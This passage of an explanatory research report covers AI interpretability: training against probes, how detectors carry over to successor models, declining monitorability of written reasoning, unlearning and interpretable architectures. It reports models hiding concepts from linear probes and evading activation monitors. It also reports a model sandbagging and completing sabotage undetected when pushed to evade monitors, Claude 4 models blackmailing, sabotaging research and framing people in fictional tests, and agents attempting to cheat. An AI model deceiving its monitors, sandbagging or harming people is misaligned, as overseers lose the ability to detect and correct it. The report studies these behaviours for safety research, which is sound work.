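A developer could respond by finding the new direction and removing it too. The team did this at regular intervals in another small network. When they waited at least 20 steps between removals, the network had time to rebuild the concept in a form that a linear probe could read. When they waited 10 steps or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe recovered the concept almost perfectly. The network also kept using the concept, since its accuracy stayed at 80% and couldn't have exceeded about 65% without it.

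The new code was roughly the unwanted feature multiplied by a useful one. This resembles the earlier example of two numbers whose signs match when a model is deceptive, which no linear probe can read. Nanda feared that refitting a probe in a language model's loss could cause this kind of damage, but in this experiment the researchers repeatedly removed a direction from a tiny network instead. The language models in the harmfulness experiments showed little sign of such a code. Nonlinear probes were only 0.02 to 0.04 better than linear ones, and the gap was similar in a model trained without any penalty for harm.

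### Steering and removal while a model learns

Steering a model or removing a direction during training is a separate case, because the model has no detector score to lower. *Persona Vectors* (2025) included preventative steering. Also in 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted directions during training. Nanda, a co-author, says this method seems to "somewhat work".

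The formula above shows why removing a concept sometimes works, even though it failed in the bird experiment. If the model can fit its training examples equally well without the unwanted concept, E(δx) soon approaches zero, and training no longer pushes the model to relearn it. This may be true of a model that can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general. In the bird photos, the background always predicted the right answer, so training kept pushing the model to use it again.

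Fel and colleagues compared preventative steering with other methods on OLMo 3 7B, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during DPO. An AI judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, so the developers couldn't easily remove the cause from the data. Steering did better than filtering the data or penalising sycophantic answers, which reduced sycophancy but also interfered with other things the model was meant to learn.

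The best method penalised the model for relying on sycophancy when it preferred one answer to another. If s is the strength of the preference, h the activation and v the direction for sycophancy, the penalty is proportional to the square of

(∇s·v)(h·v).

The penalty is proportional to the square of the product of two factors. The first is how much s would change if the activation moved along v, and the second is how far along v the activation already is. If they are 0.3 and 2, their product is 0.6 and its square is 0.36. Training can reduce the penalty by making the preference depend less on sycophancy or by making the activations represent less of it, and the second way could make sycophancy harder to detect.

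Detection still mostly worked in OLMo. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe separated the examples perfectly. The model kept the benefits of DPO with almost no increase in sycophancy, and the method also worked on versions with 13 and 32 billion parameters. But in the image model, the same kind of penalty sometimes removed so much information about the background from the last layer that even a new nonlinear probe failed. The main tests of detection in OLMo covered this penalty, not preventative steering, so it remains unclear how well probes work after steering.

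### When training improves behaviour and when it hides it

Behaviour tended to improve when the detector caught nearly all the bad answers, including new kinds that appeared during training, and when a good answer could earn as much reward as a bad one. Keeping the model close to an honest starting model also helped. Whether the original detector kept working depended largely on whether gradients passed through the activations it read. Behaviour can improve even when the original detector fails. Training with refitted probes at ETH, for example, made models less harmful, but the original probe stopped working.

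A detector that is accurate enough for one training run may be too weak for another. When Cundy and Gleave repeated their experiment with a reward model that was better at learning which lies the detector would miss, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies, instead of about 60%, for training to produce mostly honest models. More capable models might learn faster which lies go undetected, though their lies may also be easier to detect. The lie detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but Cundy and Gleave didn't train the largest model against it. They also note that developers now use lower values of β when they train models to reason, which would reduce the protection from regularisation.

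Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the fault. Researchers had these for toxicity, harmful answers and instructed lies, but they have very few for strategic deception. A developer who damaged a deception probe might therefore be unable to replace it or even to notice the damage. Most of these experiments tested only probes. Nanda has asked whether training against a probe would break other tools, such as activation oracles, and the answer could affect which tools a developer keeps in reserve.

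The trained language models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and the main comparisons of frozen and refitted probes used between 30 and 400 updates. A frontier model may train for much longer, on many tasks at once. None of the models was known to have a hidden goal that it could protect by misleading the probe, although other researchers have found that language models can learn to evade activation monitors, including some that were not used in training. A more demanding test would train a model organism with a hidden goal for thousands of updates on tasks where acting on that goal earned reward. It would also keep several kinds of detector out of training and check them on the model's own misbehaviour as well as on dataset text.

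## Whether tools, findings and repairs carry over to the next model

A developer who keeps a detector out of training still has to find out whether it works on the next model. That model may start as a copy of the current one and train further, or it may start from random weights, in which case only the developer's data, code and methods carry over. Measurements of the old model's activations don't apply directly to a model trained from random weights, but the developer can rebuild the tools, look for the same faults and repeat any change to training that fixed them.

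### What developers must refit

A linear probe works only if the information stays where it was. The first worked example used weights of (0.9, −0.4, 0.2) and a bias of −0.5, and the probe flagged a cyberattack request whose activation was (1.2, 0.5, 0.8). Suppose a successor computes the same three numbers in a different order, (0.5, 0.8, 1.2). The old probe then gives

0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.13,

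so it misses the request, although the successor represents harmfulness just as clearly. Two separate training runs have no particular reason to put information in the same place, and the successor's activations may be longer.

Refitting a linear probe takes little computation. The developer runs the old labelled texts through the new model and fits again, which for an activation with 8,000 entries means finding 8,001 numbers. Another option is to translate the old probe. The developer runs both models on the same texts and fits a matrix M that turns the new model's activation h′ into an estimate of the old model's. The old probe's score is then

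w·(Mh′) + b = (Mᵀw)·h′ + b,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. This is just a linear probe on the new model, and the developer needed no labels to find it. But it works only if the two models represent the property in corresponding ways, and the developer needs labelled examples from the new model to check that.

Probes may keep working on a model after further training. In Goodfire's hallucination experiment, the existing probes still worked on Gemma after 360 training steps. But the same kind of probe can perform very differently on separately trained models, as it did on Qwen and Nemotron in the July lie-detection contest.

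Sparse autoencoders take much more work to replace. One with a million features for an 8,000-entry activation has about 16 billion weights in its encoder and decoder, and people or other models have to name its features again. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features. A feature useful in one model may therefore have no counterpart in the autoencoder for the next. Natural language autoencoders start as copies of the model they describe, so training them takes more compute as models grow. The developer must also choose a layer again, and choosing the wrong one in the auditing game hid the planted goal.

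### Less of the reasoning in writing

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. That advantage is shrinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the decline holds "across most output token lengths", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

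Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it has more control over what it writes there. Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI's researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could underperform on purpose and sometimes complete sabotage tasks without being detected. These tests mostly show what Astra can do when told to hide. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning.

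Astra also has a different architecture. It uses recurrent depth, passing its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Fortune (2026) reports that, as a result, part of its reasoning is not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused The Information, which broke the story, of causing undue alarm, and said the company had limited the technique's role. OpenAI attributes little or none of the loss in monitorability to recurrent depth. The technique may still make inspection harder, because a probe would have to suit a particular pass through a layer as well as the layer itself.

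Developers need inspection more when written reasoning becomes less informative. Suppose there are 100 cases of misbehaviour, and a probe catches 40% of them, independently of a monitor that reads the chain of thought. If the monitor catches 80 cases, the probe adds 8 of the remaining 20. If the monitor catches only 40, the probe adds 24 of the remaining 60. The probe then contributes three times as much with the same accuracy, but the number of cases both checks miss rises from 12 to 36.

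The same change could make a model look better behaved. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A monitor whose catch rate fell from 80% to 40% would also raise half as many flags, even if the model behaved as before. Astra did better on other tests too, such as staying within its authorised scope, so the improvement is probably at least partly real. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider the limits of its monitoring.

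Less informative written reasoning could even make inspection of a model's internals less reliable. If newer models write down an intention to deceive less often, researchers will have fewer clearly labelled examples for refitting probes and fewer ways to check what a probe has found. They could reuse examples from older models, but the deception in those examples may look quite different from the new model's.

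### Whether the same fault will be there

Companies already treat what they learned about one model as evidence about the next. Anthropic's August Risk Report cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. It also lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The release of Claude Opus 5 shows a weakness in this kind of argument. Anthropic justified the release partly on the grounds that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. It published the system card a day after beginning the review that uncovered the cybersecurity incidents, one of which involved the same underlying model as Fable 5. If the assessment of Fable 5 was too favourable, the case for Opus 5 had the same error.

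Inspection findings also differ in how much they depend on one model's details. Biderman and colleagues discuss a comparison of circuits (groups of components that carry out particular tasks) across checkpoints and model sizes, in which the high-level mechanisms were consistent but the specific components could vary. Other researchers have found that a behaviour in one model may be absent from another trained on slightly different data. The rhyme experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Opus 4.6 suggested that a developer could reasonably expect a successor to plan its rhymes, but shouldn't expect to find the plan at the same layer.

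A finding about the cause of a fault is more useful for the next model than one about where the fault shows up. Any model trained on the mismatched translations that apparently led Claude to reply in Russian would probably learn the same habit, whatever its activations looked like. Biderman and colleagues argue more generally for studying training itself, because an account of a training process can apply to every model it produces.

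They also cite a result on memorisation, the tendency to reproduce training text word for word. Intermediate checkpoints of a large model were better predictors of its final memorisation than smaller, fully trained models were. If the same is true of deception or reward hacking, a developer would learn more by inspecting the successor early in its training than by studying the finished predecessor in greater depth. However, early checkpoints may not be capable enough to show the fault. Hubinger had the same worry about inspecting today's models.

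### Repairs that reach unfamiliar situations

Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that this had worked when people mainly chatted with models, but stopped being enough once models acted on their own as agents. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

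Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such behaviour came mostly from a gap in the model's training, not from training that had accidentally rewarded it. The model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

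The researchers then compared several ways to repair Claude Sonnet 4. The most obvious was to train it on invented scenarios much like the tests, with replies in which the assistant refused to act unethically. Other versions used replies that also discussed the assistant's values. In the "difficult advice" data, the user faced the ethical dilemma instead, and the assistant only gave advice.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour across the three tests |
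|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with refusals | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Difficult advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The models in the bottom two rows differed on a separate automated audit, despite their similar results in the table. Training on the scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on difficult advice did better overall than the others. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. Results also depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit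 its constitution.

Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like the tests. This may help explain why Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in the earlier suppression experiment, since a repair learned from test-like scenarios could well depend partly on the model recognising such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

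The researchers don't report using inspection to find the cause or design the repair. They changed the training data, retrained and measured behaviour. They don't fully understand why the methods work, and mention interpretability only as one way to find out. For Sonnet 4.5, inspection showed that a repair was weaker than the ordinary test suggested.

Anthropic has used these methods on every released model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it has no systematic evidence on how they work at larger scales. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning, though that training was also aimed at making the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so their pretraining data couldn't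 have included it. Later models' data could have, which makes a low score harder to interpret, as does the rising test awareness that cheema tracks across recent Claude releases.

Lindsey was less hopeful in December 2026, when he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His view is compatible with the success of the difficult-advice data, since Kutasov and colleagues also saw the most direct repair fail to generalise. But developers can't yet tell in advance whether a repair will generalise, so they have to test each one in situations that its training didn't cover.

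### Repairs on larger and stronger models

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a more direct test of whether repairs work on larger models. It had Claude agents search for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, in small open models. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model and tested it, then started again. Anthropic measured success by the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method covered:

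(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The agents closed an average of 85% of the gap for deception. For a model that started at 40 out of 100, that would mean reaching 91. Across the ten faults, the figure ranged from 26% to 96%. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those they had used in the search. Six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20% of the gap for deception, but they had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results.

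The agents could train the larger models with the same methods, so the study shows that a training method can carry over, but not that the larger models had the faults for the same reasons. It also covered only faults that benchmarks could measure, and the larger models were 4.7 times the size of the smaller ones, a modest difference if a successor also differs in architecture and tasks.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair a more capable model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 taken before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempted solutions, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best solution used just over 2,000 training examples. This is some evidence that a weaker model can repair a stronger one, at least where a benchmark can confirm the result. Anthropic did not test whether any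 of the repairs would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Among the repairs Anthropic describes, only the one for sycophancy clearly used a model's internals. Nearly all the methods for reducing it trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and Claude used steering to produce cleaner examples rather than to discover what was wrong. The next model wouldn't need the old steering direction, because the developer could reuse the examples or find a new direction.

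The study also relied on written reasoning to oversee its own agents. Claude Opus 4.8 checked about 1,600 of their transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this check caught most of the attempts, because they still tended to appear in the reasoning. It warns that this may not hold for future models, so a developer that uses models to align their successors will have to find other ways to check their work.

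### Knowledge that is hidden but not removed

Some repairs aim to remove knowledge rather than change behaviour. In unlearning, developers train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, while keeping its other abilities. Researchers reported in November 2026 that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide this knowledge instead of removing it.

A model that has lost dangerous knowledge and one that still stores it may look the same from their answers, since both fail to answer dangerous questions. Researchers can test for stored knowledge by measuring how quickly it returns with training. If a model that never had the knowledge needs 1,000 examples to reach a certain score, and the treated model needs 20, the treated model was probably still storing most of it. Researchers can also look for the information in the model's activations, although,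 as with hidden goals, finding nothing would be weaker evidence than finding something.

Knowledge that remains in a model after treatment is a more serious problem if a successor starts from the same weights. The successor inherits that knowledge, and its developer could accidentally restore access to it during ordinary training. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, and others in which people bypassed safety training by phrasing requests in the past tense or in a less common language. A successor that starts from random weights inherits no hidden knowledge, but it will learn the same information again if its pretraining data still includes it.

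Biderman and colleagues compare such repairs to fixing a film's mistakes after shooting. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's bias remained. A successor without the added words could easily show the same bias.

### Building the successor to be readable

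A developer could avoid some of the refitting by training each model to use concepts that people have already named. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B. They first built a system to label text with more than 33,000 concepts, and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training data. They then added a module near the model's output that represents the final activation as a sum of these concepts and a remainder:

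h = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + r.

Here each e is the direction for one concept, each c is how strongly the concept is present, and r is whatever the named concepts leave out. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying h by a list of weights W for that token, so the score divides exactly into

h·W = c₁(e₁·W) + c₂(e₂·W) + … + r·W.

Suppose that "chemistry" contributes 1.2 to a token's score, "cooking" contributes 0.2 and the remainder contributes 0.6, for a total of 2.0. Removing "chemistry" lowers the score to 0.8. Researchers can calculate each concept's direct effect on the output this way, whereas with an ordinary probe they have to test whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

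Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of computing power. They found a small performance penalty that stayed constant with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved. The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and they estimate that it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That difference makes it hard to say how much of the performance gap comes from making the model interpretable. A company competing at the frontier might reject even a small penalty, and nobody has yet shown that the results hold for frontier-sized models.

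The exact sum also covers only the last step. It doesn't explain why the layers before the concept module, which do most of the model's processing, activated a concept. A plan to deceive a grader might not match any of the 33,000 labels, or might affect the output mainly through the remainder. If developers penalised the named concepts in later reinforcement learning, the remainder's role could grow, for much the same reason that training against a probe can hide a fault.

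The design does, however, have an advantage over tools added after training when researchers compare one model with its successor. The developer could train every successor on the same labels, so that a concept kept its name and intended meaning even if its direction changed. If the influence of "deception" then rose between two models, the change would be easier to interpret than a difference between two separately trained autoencoders, provided the developer checked that the label still fitted the new model's behaviour.
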